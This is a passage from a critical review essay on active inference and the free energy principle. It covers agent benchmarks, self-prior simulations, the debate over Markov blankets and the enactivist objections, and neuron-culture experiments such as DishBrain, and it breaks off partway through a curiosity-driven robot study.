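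A simpler test suggests that DAIF's advantage comes from exploiting hidden simplicity in the environment. Akgül and colleagues built grid worlds in which the agent saw a two-dimensional position, but in some of them only one hidden dimension mattered. In those worlds, DAIF kept finding the best state as the distance to it grew, while an ordinary distributional learner and a learner with an explicit model both failed. In worlds without this hidden simplicity, the three performed about equally well over long distances.

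So the benefit seems to come from how the agent organises what it perceives, which supports active inference as a source of engineering ideas. But DAIF doesn't calculate expected free energy and has no separate term for information gain. It explores because of uncertainty in its own estimates and noise that its designers add to its actions. The designers of the 19 tasks set its goals by choosing what to reward.

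### Can evolution or learning supply the preferences?

De Vries thinks active inference still differs from reinforcement learning in an important way. In reinforcement learning, an engineer has to design a reward for each problem, and the agent has no principled way to handle uncertainty about whether that reward is right. An active inference agent minimises free energy whatever the problem. Its preferences are part of its model of the world, so it can learn their parameters from experience, as it can for any other part of the model.

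The first half of this argument is weak. A reinforcement learner also maximises the same quantity in every problem, the expected sum of future rewards, and the engineer has to specify those rewards. An engineer who uses active inference has to specify preferences instead. De Vries says so later in the same paper, where the practitioner specifies both the predictive model and the preference model. Ideally, in his view, the engineer would write only high-level preferences, such as the desired end states for a cleaning robot, and the robot would learn the rest of its model. This would save a lot of work, but a person would still have chosen the robot's goal. De Vries also says that the engineering case for active inference remains "largely unvalidated", and he offers no benchmark comparisons.

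Active inference has a better reply for living things such as bacteria, because natural selection, rather than a designer, shaped their preferences. *Active inference and learning*, a 2016 paper, says that free energy reflects the probability of survival in an evolutionary setting. De Vries describes natural selection as a slow form of learning that shapes the structure of an organism's model.

This removes the designer, but it doesn't favour active inference over reinforcement learning, whose theorists can equally say that natural selection gave animals their reward systems. The link between free energy and survival also holds only while an animal lives in conditions like those that shaped its preferences. Sea turtle hatchlings crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which is usually the sea on a dark beach but may be a car park near a town. A hatchling that crawls to the car park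 satisfies its preference for brightness, so its free energy may be low, but it will probably die.

The other possibility is that an agent learns its preferences during its life. This would be more distinctive, because a preference in active inference is a probability distribution, which an agent can learn just by counting how often different things happen to it.

### A sticker on the arm

Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior*, tried to build a simulated infant that sets its own standard for what to pursue. They distinguish between where an agent's motivation is calculated and who sets the standard. A robot that keeps its battery at 50 per cent calculates the shortfall itself, but they call its motivation extrinsic because somebody else chose the figure. They gave the infant a self-prior, a running record of its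 past sensations that also serves as its preferences, so it comes to prefer the sensations it has often had.

In the simpler version, the infant's right hand can be in one of five positions, three of them over the left arm, which has a touch sensor at each. Hand position and touch together make 40 possible sensations. At each step the hand can stay still or move one place left or right, and the agent compares all 81 sequences of four moves.

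At first the agent had no record and preferred every sensation equally, so it ignored a sticker on its arm. It then moved its hand at random for 10,000 steps without a sticker, and learned that it feels a touch directly under its hand when the hand is over the arm, and no touch otherwise. The researchers then put a sticker on the first sensor while the hand was off the arm, so the agent felt a touch where its hand was not. This was very improbable under the self-prior, and the agent moved its hand to the sticker. When the researchers moved the sticker to the third sensor, the agent moved its hand there too.

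The agent wasn't rewarded for touching stickers. It wasn't curious either, because Kim and colleagues had given it a perfect model of how its sensations and movements work, so it had nothing to learn about them. But "reaching for a sticker" overstates what the agent wanted. With its hand on the sticker, the agent felt one touch under the hand, exactly as it would have with no sticker there, so the reach made the sticker undetectable. In this simple version the agent couldn't take the sticker off, and its preferences gave it no reason to want that in particular.

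A more realistic version of the agent had neural networks, jointed arms and a patch of 2,400 touch sensors on the forearm. It could remove the sticker by keeping its hand on it for ten steps in a row. The agent reached for the sticker and kept touching it until it came off. Averaged over 64 runs, expected free energy fell as the hand approached and was lowest after the sticker was gone.

Kim and colleagues still built in quite a lot. They chose the rule that the agent should make its sensations match its past ones, and they chose which senses the rule covered. In the realistic version, they also controlled which sensations counted as normal for the agent. The agent learned how the world works from all its training episodes, half of which had a sticker, but the researchers selected the data for the self-prior so that only about 5 per cent of the episodes in it had one. If the self-prior had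 used the same mix, stickers would probably have been less unusual for the agent, and it would probably have had a weaker drive to reach for them.

In the simple version, the experimenters then left a sticker at the third sensor for another 20,000 steps, and the agent got used to it. It still reached for a sticker at the first sensor, but when the sticker was back at the third, it moved its hand more or less at random. This is reasonable for stickers, and people stop noticing a ring on their finger in much the same way, but it would be disastrous for hunger. An agent that learned all its preferences like this would come to prefer being hungry if it was hungry for long enough. Similarly, a SMiRL agent would get the same reward from steady hunger as from steady fullness.

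Kim and colleagues recognise the danger and say that set points needed for survival must not change arbitrarily. Their equations put these in a separate, fixed set of preferences, which they left out of the experiment to keep it simple. But this brings back the original question for the preferences that matter most, because a preference that stays fixed whatever the agent experiences must come from a designer or natural selection. If the agent instead learns a preference only from how often things happen, the preference is more fully its own, but it will drift towards whatever the agent happens to experience.

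Real animals combine learned preferences with fixed bodily ones. A rat that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoids that food afterwards. It has learned this preference from the food's effect on its body, not from how often it has eaten it. To do the same, an artificial agent would need a measure of how well its body is doing, which it could use to learn further preferences. Reinforcement learners that calculate reward from bodily needs already work roughly like this. Kim and colleagues leave combining the two kinds of preference to future work.

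### Is a desire a kind of prediction?

Other critics object to treating preferences as predictions, whoever supplies them. The philosopher Colin Klein, who pointed out that a man in a dark room could predict his own starvation, argued that theories built on prediction have no good account of motivation. In 2020 the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press objected that such theories blur the difference between beliefs and desires, which is needed to explain much of what people do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, likewise argues that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. Someone with a lottery ticket wants to win but expects to lose, and someone on the way to the dentist may expect pain but doesn't want it.

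Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by asking what should change when a person's mind and the world disagree. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list doesn't match the basket, the man should change what is in the basket, but if the detective's record doesn't match, the detective should change the record. A desire is like the shopping list, and a belief is like the detective's record.

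By this test, a planning agent's preferences are desires. As Torresan's agents gained experience, they revised their beliefs about where each plan led, but they still preferred the bottom right square and changed their behaviour to satisfy that preference. Such an agent can also handle the lottery and dentist cases, just as it could forecast drunkenness and still prefer sobriety.

This answers Byrnes's examples, but only by keeping beliefs and desires separate. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* describes active inference as treating the symmetry between beliefs and preferences as essential to being an agent. The two are mathematically symmetrical, since both are probability distributions and the agent compares them directly, but they differ in use because new evidence changes the agent's beliefs and not its preferences.

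Writing a desire as a probability can also distort it. If an agent's preference gives eating a probability of 90% each day, the agent matches it exactly by going hungry one day in ten, which hardly anyone who wants food would want. Moving the probability closer to 100% avoids the problem, but the closer it gets, the more the agent behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser.

The self-prior is an exception to this division between beliefs and desires, because it records what the agent has experienced and the agent also acts to make the world match it. Kim's simulated infant therefore wants things by predicting more of what it has known, which the critics thought impossible, and it stops wanting them when the evidence changes. Some human wants may work like this, such as wanting to sit in one's usual chair. Thirst doesn't, because someone who has been thirsty for days still wants water.

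## Is minimising free energy the same as maintaining oneself?

If experience alone cannot fix an organism's preference for water, something else must, and some defenders of the free energy principle think physics does. They propose to treat the states a living thing keeps returning to throughout its life as the ones it prefers. If they are right, nobody has to specify the preferences separately. Minimising free energy would also be the same process as the self-maintenance from which enactivists derive needs, so the two programmes could merge. Several philosophers have welcomed the idea, but some leading enactivists reject it.

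### A cell and its Markov blanket

Friston made the argument in 2013, in a paper called *Life as we know it*. It applies to anything that lasts and has a boundary, and he defines the boundary statistically. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, in the sense that anyone who knew the exact state of the blanket could learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside:

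p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

For a bacterium, the inside is the chemistry of the cell and the outside is the water around it. The blanket consists of sensory states and active states. Sensory states, such as whether a receptor has bound a sugar molecule, respond to the water and affect the chemistry. Active states, such as the spin of the flagella that drive the cell, respond to the chemistry and affect the water. If a biologist knew all these states exactly, measuring the sugar in the water would not help her predict the chemistry. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022), a statement of the theory by Maxwell Ramstead, Friston and others, adds that a blanket is a boundary between variables and need not be a surface in space, though a cell's wall may be both.

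Friston also assumes that the system settles into a nonequilibrium steady state. "Nonequilibrium" means the system uses energy to stay as it is. "Steady" means the probability of finding it in each state stops changing, even though it keeps moving from one state to another. For example, a person's heart rate rises and falls all day, but the share of time it spends near 60 beats a minute may be the same this month as last.

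Each state of the blanket has a most likely inside state and a most likely outside state. Matching these up lets us treat the bacterium's chemistry as standing for the sugar around it, much as a belief would. The system also tends to drift back from improbable states to probable ones, so its movement lowers surprise on average. Friston can therefore describe the bacterium as if it inferred what was around it and acted to stay in its usual states. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, say the same of any "thing" that reaches such a steady state.

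The mathematics also seems to account for wants. *On Bayesian Mechanics* treats the steady-state probabilities as prior preferences. A human body is nearly always close to 37 degrees, so on this reading it prefers to be near that temperature, without anyone having to choose the number.

In the same 2013 paper, Friston linked the argument to autopoiesis, the self-production by which enactivists explain a cell's needs. In 2018, he and Micah Allen wrote that autopoietic views rest on much the same idea, that an organism acts to gather evidence of its own existence. Michael Kirchhoff and colleagues argued that year that living means conserving a boundary, and that this boundary is a Markov blanket. A body would then have blankets within blankets, from its cells up to its skin. *Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) makes the strong claim that any system distinct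 from its surroundings must minimise free energy, and will dissolve if it fails to.

### What do enactivists object to?

In 2022 Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that the two theories are incompatible as they stand. Among other objections, they said that Friston and his colleagues misread autopoiesis. A cell has to keep producing its membrane, whereas a crystal that forms in a solution organises itself, has a boundary and lasts, but stops producing its own parts once it has formed. Friston assumes that the blanket exists, and his argument doesn't require anything inside the blanket to produce it.

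The philosopher Kathryn Nave makes the same point, first in a 2022 commentary and then in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). She argues that organisms are unstable and hold together only through their own constant activity, while their matter keeps changing. A modeller must already know how an organism is organised to draw a Markov blanket around it, so the blanket cannot explain that organisation.

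Critics also say that a blanket treats everything that reaches an organism as a signal. Drinking gives the body evidence that water has arrived, but it also supplies the water, and a man with perfect but false evidence that he had drunk would still die of thirst. This objection may be partly about words, since a modeller could include the flow of water itself among the sensory states. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer allow that better definitions might remove the conflict.

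Di Paolo and his co-authors think history is a deeper problem. In a steady state, the probabilities of a system being in each of its states are fixed, but living things change what they are able to do. A caterpillar becomes a butterfly, and a crawling infant learns to walk. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, a defence of combining the two theories, accept that such changes are essential to life. Di Paolo and his co-authors go further and say that adaptivity itself breaks the steady state, because a cell that acts to avoid breakdown changes the rules that were leading it there.

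That last step is doubtful. A thermostat changes how a room's temperature behaves each time it switches the heating on, yet the room and thermostat together can follow fixed rules, and the share of time spent at each temperature can stay the same from week to week. An adaptive cell that switches a mechanism on and off could also be in a steady state. The argument is much stronger for the caterpillar, and for someone learning to drive, because neither is returning to an earlier way of behaving.

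Norms change too. A potter learns what counts as well-prepared clay by handling it, and then cares about differences she could not feel before. Such a norm is hard to derive from a fixed set of probabilities. Even for something as simple as body temperature, the most probable state depends on the period considered. For someone with a week of flu, 39 degrees is the usual temperature over that week but a rare one over the year. Over a few centuries, any human body is dead for most of the time. Friston and his supporters restrict the steady state to a suitable period, but then whoever picks the period also affects what the organism counts as wanting.

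Enactivists also require an agent to be the source of what it does, as a diver is when she steps off a cliff. The free energy description has no such requirement. According to *On Bayesian Mechanics*, the states inside and outside a blanket look as if they track each other. The bacterium's active states are sensory states for the water. One could therefore say that the water infers the bacterium's chemistry and acts on the bacterium, and the definition of a blanket doesn't determine which of the two is the agent.

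### How many systems does the mathematics cover?

Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that the term "Markov blanket" is used in two ways. In statistics, where the term originated, a Markov blanket is a set of variables in a model. Suppose a model says that the season affects both rain and the use of garden sprinklers, and that rain and sprinklers both make the pavement wet. The blanket of "rain" then consists of the season, the sprinklers and the wet pavement, because once these are known, no other variable in the model helps to predict whether it rained. These variables are not a physical boundary around the rain, but Friston and his supporters use the same term for a real boundary, such as a membrane, through which a thing senses and acts. Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the statistics do not justify this second use, which needs a further argument about what boundaries are.

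*How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) also raises a mathematical difficulty. It checked the principle's assumptions in the simplest systems that could satisfy them, where each variable changes in proportion to the others, the influences are weak, and random noise affects everything. It found that even if the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through sensory and active states, those states may not form a Markov blanket.

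The reason is that a blanket has a past. Suppose that a burst of activity in the blanket changed both the chemistry of a cell and the water around it a moment ago. The blanket may since have gone back to normal, but the inside and the outside both still carry traces of the burst, so each gives information about the other that the blanket's present state doesn't. If each part of the system is a single number, a blanket exists (to a good approximation, for weak influences) only when

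(sensory on outside × sensory on inside) + (active on outside × active on inside) = 0

where "sensory on outside" is the strength with which the sensory state affects the outside, and so on. If all four strengths are 0.1, the sum is 0.02 and there is no exact blanket. A one-way loop does satisfy the condition. In such a loop the outside affects only the sensory state, which affects only the inside, which affects only the active state, which affects only the outside.

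But the one-way loop fails another requirement of Friston's derivation, which is that certain circulating flows, like water going round a plughole, must not pass through the blanket. To remove these flows, Aguilera and colleagues had to cut some links in the loop and make the remaining influences between its parts equally strong in both directions. A bacterium's receptors would have to change the sugar in the water as much as the sugar changes the receptors. A theory of agents should allow for uneven influence, even though uneven influence isn't enough to make something an agent, since the air affects a thermometer far more than the thermometer affects the air.

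Their last objection applies even to systems that pass both tests. The mathematics describes the average movement of all the histories that pass through a given blanket state. If as many cars head east as west at a crossroads, their average movement is zero, even though each car is moving in a direction that depends on where it came from. Aguilera and colleagues give an example in which the real system spirals in towards a resting point while the average flow points away from it. In their simulations, the average and real movement differed even with very little noise.

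### How do defenders reply?

Defenders of the principle conceded much of this. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when indirect contact between inside and outside produces a blanket, and said that researchers still had to check whether realistic models meet those conditions. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, found the critics' derivations largely correct on two points but not fatal to the principle.

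One reply is that the critics looked at systems that were too small. Vicente Raja and colleagues had argued that the free energy principle does not apply to some interesting systems, because it requires a Markov blanket and those systems have none. In *One person's modus ponens*, Ramstead (2022) accepts the logic but denies that such systems lack blankets. He cites a proof by Sakthivadivel about "soft" blankets, which let a little through. In that proof, an index of how far a boundary falls short of a perfect blanket tends to zero as a system gains variables. A cell contains a vast number of molecules, so it may have a nearly perfect blanket even though a model with six variables has none.

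This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the theory covers too little. However, Ramstead concludes that essentially all large enough systems have Markov blankets. If so, having one cannot distinguish a cell from a crystal.

Another reply is to drop the steady-state assumption. *On Bayesian Mechanics* gives a version of the principle for whole histories instead of single states. Given a history of sensations, the most probable history of the system's internal states and actions is one that minimises total free energy over time, or at least one where small changes make no difference to the total. The probabilities need not become stable, so this version can apply to a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly. But it doesn't specify what form the history will take. The paper's account of preferences also comes from the steady-state version, so a defender who gives up the steady state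 to allow for metamorphosis needs another account of the caterpillar's preferences.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that every scientific model simplifies, and that a real agent can break the model's assumptions for a while as long as it meets them on average over a longer time. They accuse critics of the "literalist fallacy", which means expecting every property of a model to exist in the thing it represents. They also suggest that an agent which balances exploring against pursuing its goals will never settle into one pattern for long, and so will have the kind of history that enactivists care about. As far as they know, nobody has yet built formal models to show this.

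Defenders are right that simplification can be useful, and physicists learn a lot from frictionless surfaces. But physicists can also say how much friction a real surface has and when it starts to matter. Defenders would need to say how much their model leaves out of transitions such as metamorphosis, and when the omission matters. Critics think the missing part is the most interesting one. Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating the principle purely as a tool for prediction. This position is consistent, but minimising free energy is then part of a modeller's description and cannot be what keeps a cell alive.

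### Does a stone minimise free energy?

Kiverstein and colleagues accept that one can describe pebbles and pendulum clocks as minimising free energy, though hardly anyone thinks that either has needs and wants. A pebble stays in its usual states for thousands of years. Two clocks hanging from the same beam gradually come to swing in time, because each shakes the beam and the beam moves the other. On this description, each clock infers the other's motion. Weather patterns such as storms also last for a time, by using energy, and hardly anyone thinks they have needs and wants either.

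Ramstead sees this breadth as a strength. He says that a model of what a thing "believes" about its surroundings is equivalent to an outside observer's maximum entropy model, the least committed model that fits what the observer knows. This is a good reason to use the method widely, but we can't conclude much from the fact that it works, because an observer can make such a model of almost anything.

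The usual answer to the stone objection is that agents plan. A person with a fever can take a pill because she expects it to lower her temperature, whereas a hot cup of tea simply cools to room temperature. Friston and his supporters say that her model covers the future, including what would happen if she acted differently. Kiverstein and colleagues call what the clocks do "mere" active inference and distinguish it from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system chooses among sequences of actions by their expected free energy, the score that combines what an agent wants with what it would learn.

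Their example is a simulated bacterium by Alexander Tschantz and colleagues (2020). It could run forward or tumble, which changed its direction, and it had to learn what tumbling did. At first it tumbled partly to gain information. As there was less left to learn, running became more valuable whenever the agent expected it to lead to more food. The agent found its way towards food at least some of the time. Kiverstein and colleagues add that such an agent can tell how it is doing from the change in free energy, since a fall means things are going well and a rise means they are going badly. This is close to Di Paolo's adaptivity, which also depends on whether things are getting better or worse. But the signal is only as good as the agent's preferences, as with the turtle hatchlings and the car park.

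Experimenters can observe the difference that planning makes. If a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and that food later makes it ill somewhere else, it will often press less when it next sees the lever. Pressing has never been followed by illness, so the rat must be using what it knows about the result of pressing. Planning therefore separates rats from stones and pendulums, which do nothing comparable, but the things that plan are not the same set as the things that maintain themselves.

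| | Precarious? | Plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Pebble | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes | No |
| Egbert's simulated bacterium, which tumbles more when well fed | Yes | No |
| Chess program | No | Yes |
| Rat | Yes | Yes |

Egbert's bacterium is a difficult case for the proposal because it is adaptive in Di Paolo's sense but has no model of the future. If agents must plan, this bacterium is not an agent, and real bacteria may not be either. Defenders could say that a system counts as an agent if it behaves *as if* it planned. But an observer could then describe Egbert's bacterium as choosing the run with the best expected outcome, and it is not clear why the observer couldn't describe the clocks in a similar way.

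The chess program raises the opposite problem, because it plans but has no needs. Planning explains how an agent can pursue its wants flexibly, but not why it has needs, which the merger with autopoiesis was supposed to explain.

### Can each programme supply what the other lacks?

Kiverstein and colleagues think it is too early to call the free energy principle and the enactive account incompatible, and that each needs the other. The enactive account explains why anything matters to an agent, which the free energy principle does not. In turn, the free energy principle might provide the formal tools that the enactive account lacks for describing a self-maintaining network.

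They propose to give each process in such a network its own Markov blanket. Process A supports process B if A's active states keep B's sensory states within their usual range. If B also supports A, directly or through other processes, the network maintains itself. They hope to apply this to habits as well as cells, because it is easier to build a robot that forms habits than one that produces its own body. They present the idea informally and leave the models to later research.

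This answers part of Nave's objection by showing how one might describe a self-maintaining network in terms of blankets once one knows which processes belong to it, but it doesn't show how to find those processes. The definition also seems to fit the two clocks, since each keeps the other swinging in its usual rhythm. If someone takes one clock off the beam, the other may drift out of that rhythm but will not fall apart, whereas a process in a cell breaks down without the others. Kiverstein and colleagues can exclude the clocks because clocks don't plan, but planning has nothing to do with whether the parts depend on one another for their existence. The modeller still has to add precariousness, so the account of need comes from the enactive half of the theory.

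Kiverstein and colleagues also ask whether an agent that exists only in a computer can have the property it models. Tschantz and colleagues' simulated bacterium takes in no matter or energy, and nothing it does keeps it in existence. Froese and Shigeru Taguchi argued in 2019 that meaning can make no difference to an agent in a fully deterministic simulation, because the rules already settle everything it will do. If that argument works, it also applies to real bacteria, unless their chemistry leaves some of their behaviour undetermined and meaning could settle it. A better reason to doubt that the simulated bacterium needs anything is that it has no body that depends on its own activity.

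## What have experiments with living neurons and robots shown?

Unlike the simulated bacterium, a living neuron takes in nutrients and dies if its chemistry stops. Neurons grown in a dish are therefore a natural place to look for goals that nobody programmed. The best-known experiment of this kind is DishBrain, which connects a layer of brain cells to a simple version of the video game Pong.

### Neurons that play Pong

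Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew neurons on a chip covered in electrodes, which can stimulate cells and record their firing (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Some cultures came from mouse embryos and others from human stem cells, and a typical one had 800,000 to a million cells. The team connected each culture to a simulated game of Pong. Eight electrodes signalled information about the ball by which one was active and how fast it pulsed. Firing in one region of the chip moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. These regions were the same for every culture, so a culture could play better only if its pattern of firing changed.

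When the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same burst, at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the culture got four seconds of random stimulation, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.

The researchers compared the cultures with three controls: chips that held nutrient fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but got no information about the ball, and a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. They ran 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. Only the living cultures that got information about the ball had significantly longer rallies after the first five minutes. By then, both the mouse and the human cultures were also doing better than all the controls. The noise-driven paddle moved more than any other but did no better, so extra movement doesn't explain the result.

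The improvement was real but modest. For the human cells, the test statistics imply that the average gain in rally length was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains. If the gains were normally distributed, rallies got longer in roughly four out of five sessions. But the 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, so they were not fully independent. The human cultures also started out worse than the empty chips, which accounts for part of their gain. Even later in the session, they did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the empty chips. Kagan and colleagues found no robust learning from one day to the next, and the cultures seemed to start again each session.

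### Did the neurons avoid surprise?

Supporters of active inference cite DishBrain because the theory suggested which feedback to use. Nobody knew what would serve as a reward for a dish of neurons. The free energy principle implies that the neurons should act to avoid unpredictable input, so the researchers gave them unpredictable input after each miss.

Kagan and colleagues then compared three conditions in another 486 sessions. After a miss, some cultures got the random stimulation, some got a period of silence, and the rest got no feedback, so the ball bounced and the game went on. Only the cultures that got random stimulation improved significantly during a session. Later in the session, those that got silence also did better than those with no feedback, but by a smaller margin than those that got random stimulation. The researchers point out that a miss was still somewhat unpredictable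 in the silent version, because the ball restarted in a random direction. On their reading, cultures learned more when misses had less predictable results.

One measurement fits this less well. Kagan and colleagues used the disorder (entropy) of the cultures' firing as a stand-in for surprise. Silence raised this entropy even more than random stimulation did, yet the cultures learned less from silence. The researchers accept that minimising entropy may be too simple an account of what the neurons were doing.

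Another, more ordinary explanation is Hebbian plasticity, in which neurons that fire together tend to strengthen their connections. Fast stimulation encourages this. A burst just after a hit could strengthen whatever connections had moved the paddle to the right place, and random pulses after a miss could disrupt those that had moved it to the wrong place. Kagan and colleagues suggest this as a way for neurons to minimise free energy. But the same mechanism would improve a culture's play even if neurons had no general tendency to avoid surprise.

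The experiment can't show whether the cultures learned by avoiding surprise or because of the burst after each hit, since the feedback after hits and misses differed in speed and length as well as in predictability. A better test would follow each miss with four seconds of slow, perfectly regular pulses and restart the ball in the same direction every time. The cultures should then learn much less if they were avoiding surprise, but should still improve if the burst caused the learning.

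Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, go further and argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain the result, since one cannot reward a culture without knowing what it finds rewarding. This claim is too strong, because psychologists often identify what rewards an animal by seeing which consequences make it repeat an action. By that test, the burst after a hit may be a reward.

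### The argument over "sentience"

Kagan and colleagues used "sentient" to mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, whereas most people use it to mean able to feel. Thirty researchers objected in a published letter, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They defended many scientists' negative reaction and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons had shown intelligent and sentient behaviour. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022) was friendlier but called the results unsurprising and described them as "simple" circuit responses.

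Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) reply in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they meant "sentience" in a deflationary sense. They compare it with the technical use of "surprise" and propose that papers include glossaries. This makes their meaning clear, but it also amounts to conceding that the experiment is no evidence of feeling. By their definition, a bacterium that adjusts its swimming to its metabolism might be sentient too. The dispute does not affect the finding that the cultures' play improved.

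There seems to be no independent replication of the Pong result. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, which compares neural cultures with deep reinforcement learning, uses the same DishBrain system. Goal-directed learning in a dish has other support. Scientific American notes that Steve Potter's group reported it in rat neurons in 2008. UC Santa Cruz (2026) described a similar loop of recording and stimulation in which brain organoids, tiny clusters of lab-grown neurons, had to balance a virtual pole on a moving cart. According to The Daily Perspective's *Lab-Grown Brain Cells Just Passed a Classic AI Test* (2026), the success rate rose from 4.5 to 46 per cent after coaching with electrical signals. The coaching used reinforcement learning, so the experiment supports learning from feedback in general but doesn't test whether neurons avoid surprise.

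A demonstration of neurons playing the shooting game Doom shows how such results can mislead. Software has to translate the neurons' firing into moves, and if that software also learns, it may learn to play the game by itself. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, reports that the demonstration's developer warned of this. The objection applies less to DishBrain, because its rule for turning firing into paddle movements did not learn.

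### Predicting what a culture will learn

A more exact test of the free energy principle used rat neurons that only received input. Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, gave the neurons a simple version of the problem people solve when they follow one voice at a noisy party. Two hidden sources switched on and off at random, and 32 electrodes passed a mixture of them to the culture. Half of the electrodes followed the first source 75 per cent of the time and the second source 25 per cent of the time. The other half did the reverse. Over 100 sessions, some groups of neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, though they received no signal identifying the sources.

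To predict this learning, Isomura and colleagues fitted a simple network model to the neurons' responses in the first ten sessions and worked out which free energy function the model was minimising. They then calculated, without using any later data, how the connections should change if the network kept minimising that function. Across 30 experiments, the predicted connection strengths were within 4 per cent of the strengths estimated from the later recordings, by the researchers' measure of squared error. The model also predicted over 80 per cent of the responses in session 100.

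The researchers also tested a prediction about drugs. In the model, how easily a neuron fires corresponds to a prior belief about how often a source is on. Simulated networks learned badly when the researchers set this prior to 0.2 or 0.8 instead of the correct value, 0.5. Real cultures were also worse at learning to separate the sources when given a drug that made their neurons less excitable or one that made them more excitable.

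This is good evidence, and it partly answers the charge that the free energy principle fits any result. Isomura and colleagues accept that the principle can describe almost any data after the fact, which is why they wanted predictions. But they derived those predictions from a form of Hebbian plasticity combined with a process that keeps activity in balance, a rule they had proved also minimises free energy. Anyone could have made the same predictions from the plasticity rule without mentioning free energy. They reply that a naive Hebbian rule fails at this task, and that free energy shows how to balance the two processes. That makes the principle useful for choosing a rule, but the experiment doesn't show that neurons follow the rule *because* it minimises free energy.

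The experiment also provides little evidence about goals. The culture's firing had no effect on the stimulation it received, so the culture could not act to bring anything about.

### Reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour

Friston and colleagues return to Pong in a simulation and use it to distinguish three kinds of behaviour. Reactive behaviour responds to the present, like a thermostat. Sentient behaviour, in their technical sense, depends on the agent predicting what it will sense if it acts a certain way. They think insects may be capable of this. Intentional behaviour aims at a particular future state of the world, perhaps many steps away, and they suggest that mammals may be capable of it.

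The simulated player's input was a grid of five by six pixels. It started with no information about what any situation looked like or that it could control the paddle. After a miss, all the pixels became random. Within about two minutes of simulated time, it played rallies of up to seven hits, though nobody had given it a reward or a preference for hitting the ball.

Friston and colleagues explain that the player learned which situations led to noise and avoided them because their high ambiguity raised its expected free energy. The player had no preferences, so it sought only information, and noise gave it none about where the ball was. Its apparent want to hit the ball may therefore be a by-product of seeking clear observations. The same tendency helped keep Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent at its food source.

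The simulation shows only that avoiding ambiguity could produce short rallies like those in the dish, not that the neurons work this way. The simulated player also started with a large advantage, since its designers had built in the fact that the game runs through a fixed cycle of 40 states.

In a wider, shallower box, the player had to move the paddle earlier, and its rallies were never longer than four hits. The researchers then gave it an intention, by listing the states in which the paddle hits the ball and having it plan backwards from them. Backward planning first finds every state from which the agent can reach the goal in one move, then every state from which it can reach those, and so on until the list includes the agent's present state. The agent then avoids any move that would take it off the route:

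P(action) ∝ exp(−G − H)

G is the action's expected free energy, and H is a large penalty for leaving the route. With this addition, the player was fluent after about three minutes. The cultures never played that well, so Friston and colleagues say the cultures' behaviour may have been sentient but not intentional. The journal version, *Active Inference and Intentional Behavior*, has a more cautious abstract. It says that neuronal networks reorganise their activity in structured surroundings, whereas the preprint says that they "spontaneously learn" without reward.

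The researchers tried the same method in a maze with white squares and unpleasant black ones. The agent could see only the square it was on. It first explored for 256 steps, covering the whole maze before returning to squares it had already visited, because it could learn most from unvisited ones. The researchers then gave it a destination. With a weak dislike of black squares (a log-odds preference of 1), it took a shortcut across one of them. With a stronger dislike (4), it took a route of about 20 steps that avoided them all.

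The last test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player rearranges balls on three towers to match a target. This version had four balls and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents tried the same 100 problems, and both evaluated only their next move. One preferred arrangements that looked like the target, and it failed whenever the solution took five moves or more. The other planned backwards from the target and solved every problem, including some that took eight moves or more.

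The comparison shows that backward planning helps a short-sighted agent, which computer scientists have known for decades from dynamic programming. An ordinary search would also solve the puzzle, since there are only 360 arrangements and every legal move is already known. Friston and colleagues supplied the goal each time, which they compare to telling a child what is expected of her. Their "intentional" agents pursue goals better than the others but have no more control over what those goals are.

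### A robot that learns commands by playing

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) ran a larger test of curiosity in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*. Their simulated robot looked like a small truck crane, with wheels, an arm, a low-resolution camera and touch sensors. It had to learn to obey commands such as "push left the red pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

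The robot learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward at each step made of three parts:

reward = task reward + η × information gain + α × randomness of movement

Here η and α set how much the last two parts count. The component of the robot that predicts sensations learns to keep the information gain small, while the component that chooses movements learns to make it large. Millidge and colleagues had pointed out this change of sign. Whenever the robot completed one of the possible actions, even the wrong one, a voice named that action.

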